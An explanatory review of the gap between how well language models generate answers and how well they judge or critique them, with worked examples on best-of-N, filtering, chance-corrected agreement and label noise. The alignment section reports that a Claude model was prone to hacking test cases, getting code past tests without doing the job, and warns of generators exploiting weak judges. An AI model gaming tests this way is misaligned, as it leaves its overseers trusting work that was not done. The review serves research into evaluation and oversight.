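# How well language models generate, judge and criticise answers, compared across mathematics, code, facts, writing, safety and ethics

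## What is being compared, and why judging might be easier

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it until it answers questions, writes code and summarises documents on request. It can also assess such work, as when a user pastes in an essay and asks whether it is good or what is wrong with it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre note in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that models often verify answers more accurately than they generate them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and its size depends heavily on the subject.

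### Generator, judge and critic

Suppose a host is planning a dinner for six guests, one of them allergic to nuts, with a single oven and food due on the table at eight. A model is a *generator* when it writes the menu and cooking schedule. It is a *judge* when it assesses whether a finished plan is good, or which of two plans is better. (Researchers also call a judge a verifier, validator, discriminator or evaluator.) It is a *critic* when it describes what is wrong with a plan. A useful critic would point out that the romesco sauce contains almonds, or that the fish and the cake both need the oven at half past seven, at different temperatures. One model can fill all three roles, and in many experiments it does.

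Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared generating, judging and criticising in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI paper on models that criticise summaries. For a question Q, answer A and critique C, the generator's task is Q → A, the judge's is Q, A → {Yes, No}, where "yes" means that the answer has a flaw, and the critic's is Q, A → C. The researchers expected judging to be no harder than generating on many tasks of interest. They also expected it to be no harder than criticising. For example, people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. They thought either generating or criticising could be harder, depending on the task. Someone may know how to smile for a camera but struggle to say why another person's smile looks false, yet it is easier to find faults in a poor story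 plot than to write a good story.

A short program could also test a dinner plan by searching the ingredient lists for nuts and looking for clashes in the oven times. A program that tests an answer by fixed rules is a *mechanical checker*. The important ones in practice are proof checkers in mathematics and test suites in software. A mechanical checker can't test whether the meal would be pleasant, and it depends on somebody having written the right rules, which is harder than it looks. For example, a host who forgets that marzipan is made of almonds will write a nut checker that fails to flag a marzipan cake. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a specification to an answer, which is judging, from writing the specification, which is generation from scratch.

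To score a judge, a researcher compares its verdict with a *reference verdict*, which can come from a known answer, a program, human raters or another model. The researcher can check the ingredient list to see whether the sauce contains almonds, but has to ask people whether the menu is appealing, and people disagree. The raters employed by Saunders and colleagues agreed with one another only about 75% of the time when they compared two summaries. When a judge disagrees with a reference verdict from human raters, either the judge or the raters may be wrong.

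### Three reasons to expect an advantage

The most familiar reason judging might be easier is that it can avoid the search needed to find an answer. A player solving a sudoku tries digits, follows the consequences and backs out of dead ends, but can check a completed grid just by looking for repeats in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Computer scientists generalise this contrast using two classes of problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows manageably with their size, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, though nobody has proved it.

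A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are quick to check, so comparing P with NP leaves out every problem where checking is hard. People who cite the comparison to argue that judging is easier than generating sometimes read too much into it. Outside NP, checking can be much harder than generating. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

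Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) starts with sudoku and crosswords, which are easier to check than to solve, and then gives examples where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet ("eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and years to test. Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and with a good set of test cases nobody needs to read the code line by line. This matters for reading experiments, because a judge that has the key has a much easier task than one that must work the problem out alone.

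Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, think the search argument is stronger in fiction than in mathematics. A story has to be both good and new, and in their view newness inherently requires search, whereas a reader only has to compress a finished story into a verdict. That seems right about the work of writing, but it leaves open whether the verdict is correct. Checking the rows, columns and boxes of a sudoku settles whether the solution is correct, but a judge with poor taste can read every word of a story and still get the verdict wrong.

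A second reason is that judging may require less planning. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of reasoning as a route across a map. Each point is a statement, and an arrow runs from one statement to another that follows from it. A generator must find a route from the premises to the conclusion, and an early wrong turn may not become apparent until much later. A judge given a finished route has to check that each arrow exists. These checks are local and independent of one another, so a computer can run them all at once.

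They formalise this as a theorem about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Checking a route is in a complexity class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it. Finding a route on a plain map is as hard as any problem in a class called NL, and finding one on a map where some steps need several premises together is as hard as any problem in a class called P. Fixed-depth transformers can't solve either problem unless certain complexity classes that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

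Two of the theorem's assumptions limit what follows from it. First, it assumes a network of fixed depth, but a model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every word or fragment of a word, which gives it more computation than the proof allows. Second, and this seems more important here, the proof assumes the judge already has a table in which it can look up whether each step follows from the last. That is nearly true for the oven schedule or a proof in algebra. But if the host is wondering whether it is wrong to serve meat, people disagree about whether one step follows from the last, so no judge can look it up.

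The third reason is the length of the output. A judge may need to produce only one word, while a generator produces a sequence in which every choice constrains the next, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that the difficulty compounds with each step. As an invented example, if a cooking schedule took 200 choices, the model got each one right with probability 0.99, and any mistake ruined the plan, it would produce a sound schedule with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real mistakes are neither independent nor always fatal, so the calculation only illustrates how errors can compound. The comparison also somewhat flatters judges, because random guessing is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question but would almost never produce a sound schedule.

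A language model uses the same network to generate text and to score it. It generates text by drawing each next word from a probability distribution, and it can score somebody else's text by computing how probable that text is under the same distribution. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) argues that, even with a shared network, the two tasks can take different amounts of work and fail in different ways. Part of the reason is that judging should be compared with generating text that meets requirements, rather than with free sampling. A model can easily produce some dinner plan, but it is harder to produce one that satisfies requirements such as format, factual accuracy and safety.

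### Facts, computations and taste

Since the reasons differ, there may be more than one gap. Davidson and colleagues distinguish at least three, and the dinner plan has an example of each: whether romesco contains almonds, whether one oven can cook all the dishes in time, and whether anyone would enjoy eating them together.

*Factual* gaps resemble psychologists' distinction between recall and recognition, such as remembering a name versus picking it from a list. A model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" These questions involve little search and no chain of steps to check, so the gap more likely arises because the output is short and because, according to statistical learning theory, learning a boundary between right and wrong answers is generally easier than learning the whole distribution of questions and answers. Researchers can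 score such answers objectively and trace the ability to particular training texts. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap tended to close with more training.

*Computational* gaps are the home of the search argument: sudoku, proofs, programs. Here too researchers can score the outcome cleanly, but they have a much harder time tracing the skill to its sources, because models seem to draw their reasoning procedures from a large and scattered set of training texts. (Davidson and colleagues write that for many such problems generating is "provably harder" than checking. That overstates it, for as long as P versus NP is open.)

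People describe an *aesthetic* gap when they say they cannot write like Shakespeare but know good prose when they read it. Language models show something similar when they prefer a stronger model's output to their own but cannot match it. This gap cannot be measured objectively, and the ability to judge presumably has even more diffuse origins in the training data.

A finding about one of these gaps is weak evidence about the others. More exposure to a fact can help a model recall it as well as it recognises it, but no amount of exposure makes finding a proof as quick as checking one. Neither memory nor search explains why a model's taste should match that of human readers. Safety and ethics have no category of their own. Whether a request is dangerous is partly a question of fact, while philosophers disagree about whether the wrongness of an action is a matter of fact, reasoning or sentiment,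 so a large gap on sudoku gives little reason to expect one on moral questions.

### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and one of its main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on judgments. A model writes several answers to a request and people mark which they prefer, so nobody has to write the ideal answer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Saunders and colleagues use the same complexity classes as before to argue that a model that imitates human demonstrations is limited to problems people can solve, while a model that learns from human evaluations can reach problems whose solutions people can only check.

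*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which Jan Leike wrote while working at OpenAI, is the best-known statement of the hope. Leike argues that if evaluation is easier than generation, people can hand much of alignment research to AI systems and spend their own time evaluating the results. Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and employers spend far less time assessing staff than the staff spend working. The example closest to research is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees reach the same decision to accept or reject 77% of the time.

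That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about five papers in eight. The reviewers are picking up a real but modest signal. Many of the other examples come with a scoreboard or a product that the buyer can try.

Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. An answer built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one, and if reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code, they might find it easier to rewrite it than to find the hidden flaw. A milder form of deception has already appeared in training. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike judges that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but lists as one warning sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to "hacking test cases",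 that is, getting code past the tests without doing the job. Training rewards whatever passes, so the generator can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge or the mechanical checker.

Saunders and colleagues had listed a more basic limitation of their own work, that "[e]valuation is not always easier than generation." They planned to help human evaluators by breaking a hard judgment into helper tasks that are simpler to evaluate, as when a critic points to one flaw and a person only has to confirm it. They gave climate policy as an example of a question that might not break down in this way. To evaluate an answer about how to solve climate change, one may need to settle complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change, so the evaluator circles back without reaching an easier question.

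More recent writing treats such cases as central. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call them "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that alignment research involves many such tasks, so AIs doing this research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even without intending to deceive. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training.

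If these authors are right, judgments are least reliable where they matter most for alignment. But generators may be even worse than judges at those tasks, and Motwani and colleagues' argument about fiction suggests that judging can keep its advantage even without an answer key. Does the advantage of judging over generating shrink as tasks move from proofs and programs to values?

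## How the gap between generating and judging is measured

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and gives the right verdict on 70% of proposed answers to the same questions. These scores don't show that the model judges better than it generates. If half the proposed answers are right, guessing alone would score 50% at judging and close to zero at generating. Subtracting the guessing scores leaves 20 points for judging and 40 for generating, but these aren't comparable either, because there is no reason to think that a point on one task is equivalent to a point on the other.

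The guessing score also depends on the mix of candidates. If nine in ten proposed answers are right, a judge that says "right" every time scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a judge that always gives the commoner verdict. If α is the share of wrong candidates, the corrected score is

accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

so a judge facing 10% wrong candidates must get more than 90% of its verdicts right before it earns any credit. A lazy judge no longer looks good, but the result is still a count of verdicts, and a generator's score is a count of answers.

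To compare judging with generating, a researcher can let the judge choose among the model's own answers and measure how much better the chosen ones are.

### Picking the best of N

Saunders and colleagues draw N answers from the generator, keep the one the judge ranks highest, and compare it with a single draw. This is *best-of-N*, and in their main results N is 2. They measure quality in several ways, one of which is a win rate: how often people prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same generator. Ordinary answers win 50% of the time against each other, so anything above that comes from judging. (They score critics on the same scale, by letting the critiques do the choosing.)

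Even a perfect judge can't reach 100%. Suppose the ordinary answer is one of the N candidates. With probability 1/N it is already the best of them, so the judge picks that very answer and the comparison is a tie, which counts as half a win. The highest possible win rate is then

(1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N) = 1 − 1/(2N)

or 75% for two draws and about 94% for eight. A win rate of 60% is thus 40% of the way from chance to perfection when N is 2, but only 23% of the way when N is 8. If answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is (1 + accuracy of the chosen answers − accuracy of the generator)/2, so a judge that lifts accuracy by 15 points has a win rate of 57.5%.

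Saunders and colleagues had two reasons for testing judges on pairs of answers to the same question rather than measuring their accuracy across different questions. Their models differed a lot in how often their answers contained flaws, and a judge's accuracy would have depended on that rate. Accuracy across different questions also rewards a judge that can only tell which questions are hard, since it can label an answer flawed whenever the question looks difficult. That strategy doesn't help a judge choose between two answers to the same question.

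### Filtering the answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap by filtering instead of picking a single winner. Write J(f) for the average score of the answers from a model f, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judge gives each answer a score u, and a rule w turns that score into a weight. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one, produces a new distribution of answers, f[w(u)]. In the simplest case w is 1 for answers the judge accepts and 0 for the rest, so f[w(u)] is just the generator with its rejected answers thrown away. The gap is

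J(f[w(u)]) − J(f)

The experiments used 128 sampled answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. The judge can be the model that generated the answers or a different one.

They also propose a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement on that question, then averages over questions. The unadjusted gap may be tiny even when the judge is excellent, because a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

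Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use nearly the same quantity, which they call verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This is how much accuracy a user would gain by asking for new answers until the judge accepted one, with no limit on attempts. To test the calculation, they ran this procedure with 144 pairings of generator and judge. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely when they allowed ten attempts than three.

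### One judge, three gaps

For example, a generator might be right 60% of the time, and a judge might accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge would accept 48 of the 60 right ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so 48 of the 64 accepted answers, or 75%, would be right. The gap is the 15-point increase from 60% to 75%. Accuracy could have increased by at most 40 points, so the relative gap is 15/40, or 37.5%.

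If p is the generator's accuracy, t the share of right answers the judge accepts and e the share of wrong ones it accepts, the general formula for the accuracy of accepted answers is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)e)

Now keep the judge exactly as it is and change the generator.

| Generator right | Accepted answers right | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Judge's raw accuracy | Accuracy minus commoner verdict (points) |
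|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 13 | 17% | 64% | −16 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 72% | +12 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 49% | 79% | −16 |

The same judge yields three different gaps. If s is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the gap is p(1 − p)(t − e)/s, which approaches zero as the generator's accuracy approaches either 0% or 100%. Dividing by the room for improvement, 1 − p, gives the relative gap, p(t − e)/s, which still depends on the generator. If the judge stays fixed, the relative gap keeps rising as the generator improves, towards 50% for this judge, so it favours strong generators, whereas the original gap penalises them. In practice, e is likely to rise as the generator's mistakes get subtler, which would lower the relative gap.

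In the last column, the judge does 16 points worse than one that gives the same verdict every time, whether the generator is weak or strong. Filtering by its verdicts still improves the answers in both cases, because filtering helps whenever the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones (t > e). This is much easier than beating a constant verdict. From the same verdicts, one researcher could therefore correctly report that the judge is worse than a constant verdict, and another that it is useful for filtering.

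For this reason it helps to know t and e themselves. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the difference t − e, known as Youden's J (unrelated to the J above), or its rescaled version, balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. In the table these are 0.4 and 70% in every row. In the paper's example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher raw accuracy, 90% to A's 85%, but a judge that cleared everything would score higher than either. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, and is also the better filter, since 97.5% of the responses it clears are acceptable, against 95.9% for B.

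The relative gap also depends on how researchers average over questions. Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time on half the questions and 95% of the time on the other half. Averaging the relative gap question by question, as Song and colleagues do, gives 33%. Pooling the questions before dividing gives 19%.

Problems in real question sets vary widely in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

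Iyengar also proves that if a system submits a random accepted answer, its accuracy on a question can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are right, however many answers it draws. In the middle row of the table, five draws contain at least one right answer 99% of the time, but the submitted answer is right only about 75% of the time. A mechanical checker can avoid this limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so e is zero and every accepted answer is right. If the checker rejects some right proofs, the user can draw again. Test suites and model judges accept some wrong answers, and drawing more answers doesn't separate those from the right ones.

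*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for something close to the opposite. It defines the gap as the share of questions with at least one right answer among K draws, minus the share on which the judge selects a right one. On that definition, the judge in the example has a gap of 24 points with five draws, and a perfect judge has a gap of zero. A large gap therefore indicates poor judging, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it indicates good judging.

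### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies never let the judge select anything. They show it a fixed set of answers and report how often its verdicts match the reference verdicts. Raw agreement has the problem this section started with, since some of it is luck, and the usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, a measure of *chance-corrected agreement*:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each party kept its overall frequency of each verdict but assigned verdicts at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the middle row of the table, the reference verdict is "right" for 60% of the answers and the judge's verdict is "right" for 64%, so they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 52.8%. They actually agree on 72%, which gives a κ of 0.41.

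Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed raw agreement and κ, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 judges. On RewardBench, a judge must say which of two responses is better. The better one is equally likely to come first or second, so guessing gives about 50% agreement, and κ is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94% of the reference verdicts (κ = 0.88), and Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, agreed with 83% (κ = 0.62). On balanced pairs like these, κ mostly rescales raw agreement, which is useful mainly because 83% sounds better than it is when guessing alone would get about half right.

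κ can also mislead on unbalanced sets. For the judge in the table, it falls to 0.26 when the generator is right 20% of the time and to 0.15 when it is right 95% of the time, though the judge hasn't changed. In a more extreme case from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash had a κ of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but slightly below zero on two types that hardly ever occurred, even though raw agreement was high. When nearly every verdict is "no violation", almost all the agreement would be expected by chance, so a few disagreements over the rare cases can bring κ down to zero or below. Collot and colleagues also object to using κ when the right answer is known, because it measures whether two annotators are consistent with each other. They argue that one should measure accuracy against the right answer instead.

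### When the reference verdict is wrong

That objection assumes the reference verdicts are right. Suppose instead that they are right with probability q, that the judge is right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured agreement is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If q is the fraction of reference labels that are correct, a judge that is truly 95% accurate scores 94% when q is 0.99 and 77% when q is 0.80. A perfect judge would score only 80% in the second case. Label errors also shrink the difference between two judges' scores, multiplying it by 2q − 1. When q is 0.80, a judge that is truly 75% accurate scores 65%, so the 95% judge's lead appears to be 12 points instead of 20.

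The generation-verification gap shrinks by the same factor. If the reference errors fall equally on right and wrong answers, the 15-point gap in the worked example becomes 14.7 points when q is 0.99 and 9 points when q is 0.80. Even if judging had the same advantage in essays as in arithmetic, noisy reference verdicts on essays would make the advantage look smaller there.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, gives some idea of how large q is in practice. The model's developers audited the benchmarks they used by checking the items that at least one strong model had got wrong, and removed those whose question, options or answer key was faulty. They dropped 1.0% of an Arabic version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 18.2% of MedAraBench. The true error rates could be higher, since the audit would have missed any item on which all the models agreed with a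 wrong key.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found faulty items in sets used to test judges. The question in one safety item is why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The response marked as better is a generic statement about school safety in China, while the one marked as worse correctly observes that the question makes no sense. A judge that prefers the correct response is therefore scored as wrong.

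Benchmark errors also lower the measured accuracy of generators. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed items in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, and the measured accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. Even when the answer key is correct, a grader can make mistakes in comparing a model's answer with it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates a model's own errors from errors in the benchmark and errors by the grader, as when a rule-based program fails to recognise a correct formula written in another form.

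In open-ended work there is no key to correct, and q has to be guessed from how often people agree. If two raters are each right with probability r and err independently, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². The 75% agreement among the raters of Saunders and colleagues corresponds to an r of about 0.85, so a perfect judge of summaries would have matched any one of them only 85% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people say which of two arguments was more persuasive, and pairs of raters agreed just 56% of the time. The same calculation gives an r of 0.67. (It assumes that one argument really is more persuasive. If the raters simply have different tastes, there is no q to estimate, and a judge can only match one group's taste or another's.)

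Pooling several raters into a majority verdict reduces noise, but it can make comparisons between models and people unfair. In the persuasion experiment, a model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 56% of the time. But the majority is less noisy than a single rater, so a person compared with it would also have scored higher. A fairer test removes one rater and checks whether the model or that rater agrees more with the rest. The model did at least as well as the removed rater in 84% of such comparisons, so its advantage holds in this case. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooled verdicts often make model judges appear to match or surpass people on the items where people disagree. The choice of human verdict can make an even larger difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at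 least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

If q is known and the errors really are independent, a researcher can undo the damage by solving the formula for a:

a = (measured agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

which turns the 77% back into 95%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a fuller version that recovers separately how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers. Without such a correction, as that paper notes, the measured rates describe agreement with the annotator and not correctness.

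Errors that the judge shares with the reference have the opposite effect and raise its measured score. If a judge and a reference are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the answers. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%, and the judge looks perfect. A 95% judge measured against an 80% reference could score up to 85% if all its errors were also errors of the reference, and putting 85% into the correction formula gives an accuracy of 108%. A result above 100% shows that the errors weren't independent, but a smaller overlap could inflate the estimate without pushing it past 100%, and the inflation would then go unnoticed.

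The overlap is likely to be large when another model supplies the reference verdicts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. When the researchers used a single model in place of the answer key, it overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Adding judges does not necessarily help. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six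 of eight model judges.

### Choices that change the result

Even with perfect reference verdicts, the size of the gap depends on how the experiment is set up, including who wrote the candidate answers. Lu and colleagues had 21 models judge their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate judges, but they were no better at improving their own answers. They tended to accept their own mistakes and those of models in the same family. Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest across families, where they shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. The gap reported for the same model can therefore differ considerably depending on whose answers it judged.

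A second choice is how close the candidates are in quality. Davidson and colleagues point out that a judge can reject "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London", so an experimenter who writes the wrong answers can make a judge look better or worse. Sampling the candidates from a generator prevents this, but the gap then depends on the generator too. If the generator always gives the same answer to a question, the judge has nothing to choose between and the gap is zero, however good the judge is. Song and colleagues also found that, with the same judge, the gap is smaller when the generator is more capable, presumably because its mistakes are harder to spot.

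The measured gap also depends on whether the judge may reason before giving its verdict. Song and colleagues compared a quick method, which reads off the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct", with one in which the model writes a justification and then a score. For some medium-sized models the quick method gave a gap of zero or less, while the reasoned one gave a positive gap for all the medium and large models. A researcher who used only the quick method would have concluded that those medium-sized models could not judge their own work.

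The measured gap also depends on whether the generator checks its work as it reasons. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, both trained to reason at length, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their finished answers. A small gap in a model of this type may mean that it judges its own work badly, or that, before answering, it had already fixed the mistakes it could recognise.

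## When a model rejects its own answers

A judge can improve a generator's answers only by rejecting some of them. When one model plays both roles, every rejection contradicts an answer the model itself gave. This is useful if the answer was wrong, but a model can also reject a correct answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

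In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic test of such contradictions. They measured *generator-validator consistency*, which is how often a model's verdict on its own answer agrees with what it was trying to produce. Each trial has four parts. For example, the researchers might tell a model to make the sentence "The economy is bad" funnier (the generator query), and the model rewrites it as a joke about lighting a fire with a dollar bill (the generator response). They then ask the same model whether the rewrite is funnier than the original (the validator query), and it gives its verdict (the validator response).

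The obvious score is the share of trials in which the judge approves of the answer. But a judge that approves of everything would get 100%, so Li and colleagues added randomness in one of two ways:

- In some tasks they asked the generator for a wrong answer half the time. A trial counts as consistent if the verdict is "correct" when they had requested a right answer, and "incorrect" when they had requested a wrong one.
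- In the other tasks the judge had to choose between two options, such as the original sentence and the rewrite, which appeared in random order.

Either way, a judge that always gives the same reply scores 50%. These were the results in June 2023, in percent:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Changing the style of a text | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
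| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Planned arithmetic | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt priority | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |

The first three models are OpenAI's, and Alpaca-30B is an open model. The OpenAI models gave the same stock reply to harmful questions whichever kind of answer the researchers requested, so only Alpaca has a score on those questions, and it is close to chance.

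Models were not most consistent on arithmetic, even though its answers are objectively right or wrong. GPT-4 was far more consistent about which of two sentences was funnier than about five-digit sums. One reason may be that, as Wei points out, checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it. Alpaca's consistency on arithmetic rose to 62.9% when it could write out its reasoning.

### Whose fault is a contradiction?

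A good judge can have a low consistency score. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time when it aims for a right answer, and always succeeds when it aims for a wrong one. A perfect judge would reject the 40% of right-answer attempts that fail, so its consistency, averaged over the two tasks, would be 80%. To reach 100%, a judge would have to accept all of those failures, and filtering by its verdicts would then not improve accuracy. Unless the generator never fails, perfect consistency means a generation-verification gap of zero.

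Planned arithmetic seems to be a case where a good judge rejects a bad generator's wrong answers. The model gets an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and must change one number on the left to make the total 52. (Replacing the first 4 with 1 works.) Finding the change takes some search, but checking it takes two multiplications and an addition. With written reasoning, Alpaca was right 97.0% of the time as a judge and 44.1% as a generator. By the calculation above, a perfect judge of that generator would have a consistency of about 72%, close to the measured 71.2%.

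On the prompt priority task, the generator may have followed the wrong instruction. The model has to stay in character even when a request conflicts with the character's beliefs. For example, it may be asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the generator wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. Asked which of two people was more likely to have written this, the judge chose the Second Amendment advocate. That verdict is sensible, but it counts as a contradiction. The table therefore mixes bad judging with bad generating, so it doesn't rank subjects by how well models judge them.

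### Training for consistency

Li and colleagues also developed a way to remove the contradictions, *consistency fine-tuning*, which needs no answer key:

1. Ask the model for answers, and then for verdicts on them.
2. Throw away every pair in which the verdict doesn't match what the generator was aiming for.
3. Train the original model on the pairs that remain, raising the probability of both the answers and the verdicts.
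4. Use the trained model to produce a new set of pairs, and repeat.

Alpaca-30B started at an average consistency of 65.1%, this time with written reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks. It reached 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. Training on all the pairs left it at 63.4%, so the gain came from the filter. Some of the improvement carried over to new material. For example, consistency on writing styles absent from the training data rose from 66% to 87%.

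Averaged over the six tasks, the generator's score also rose from 64% to 77% after two rounds, and the judge's rose from 80% to 88%, although GPT-4 graded the generator on three of the tasks. The scores probably rose because answers are more likely to be correct when the generator and judge agree. On factual questions, answers in consistent pairs matched the answer key 10 percentage points more often than answers in inconsistent pairs. If one role is much stronger than the other, the pairs kept for training mostly reflect the stronger role, and training helps only the weaker one.

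But a model can be consistent and wrong, as when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then confirms it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their method avoids the problem, since accuracy rose along with consistency. The third round makes the risk look greater than they suggest. On planned arithmetic, consistency stayed at 97% while the generator's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5%. If consistency and accuracy were measured on the same kind of answers, the judge must have been accepting nearly nine in ten of the generator's wrong answers, even though it still scored 96.3% on the judging test. A smaller model, Alpaca-7B, became much more consistent about style (from 61% to 82%) while its generator got slightly worse.

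Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for many kinds of consistency, including between what a model does and how it describes or criticises what it does. They too would combine the consistency target with one based on known answers or external rewards, because training for consistency alone can settle on a trivial solution, such as a model that agrees with everything.

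### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared models with people. Someone who can write an expert summary can nearly always recognise one, they argue, whereas a model trained to reproduce expert text might learn to write it without being able to do the same. Their hypothesis is that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person will understand better by a clear margin. In symbols, with g for generating, u for understanding and ε for the margin:

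g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

The study tested understanding in two ways. In the *selective* test, a model wrote an answer to a question and also had to pick the right answer from a list. Crowdworkers rated the written answers and took the multiple-choice test themselves. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. Both models showed this pattern on 7 of the 13. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the wrong options were plainly off the subject and 19% if they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well on both.

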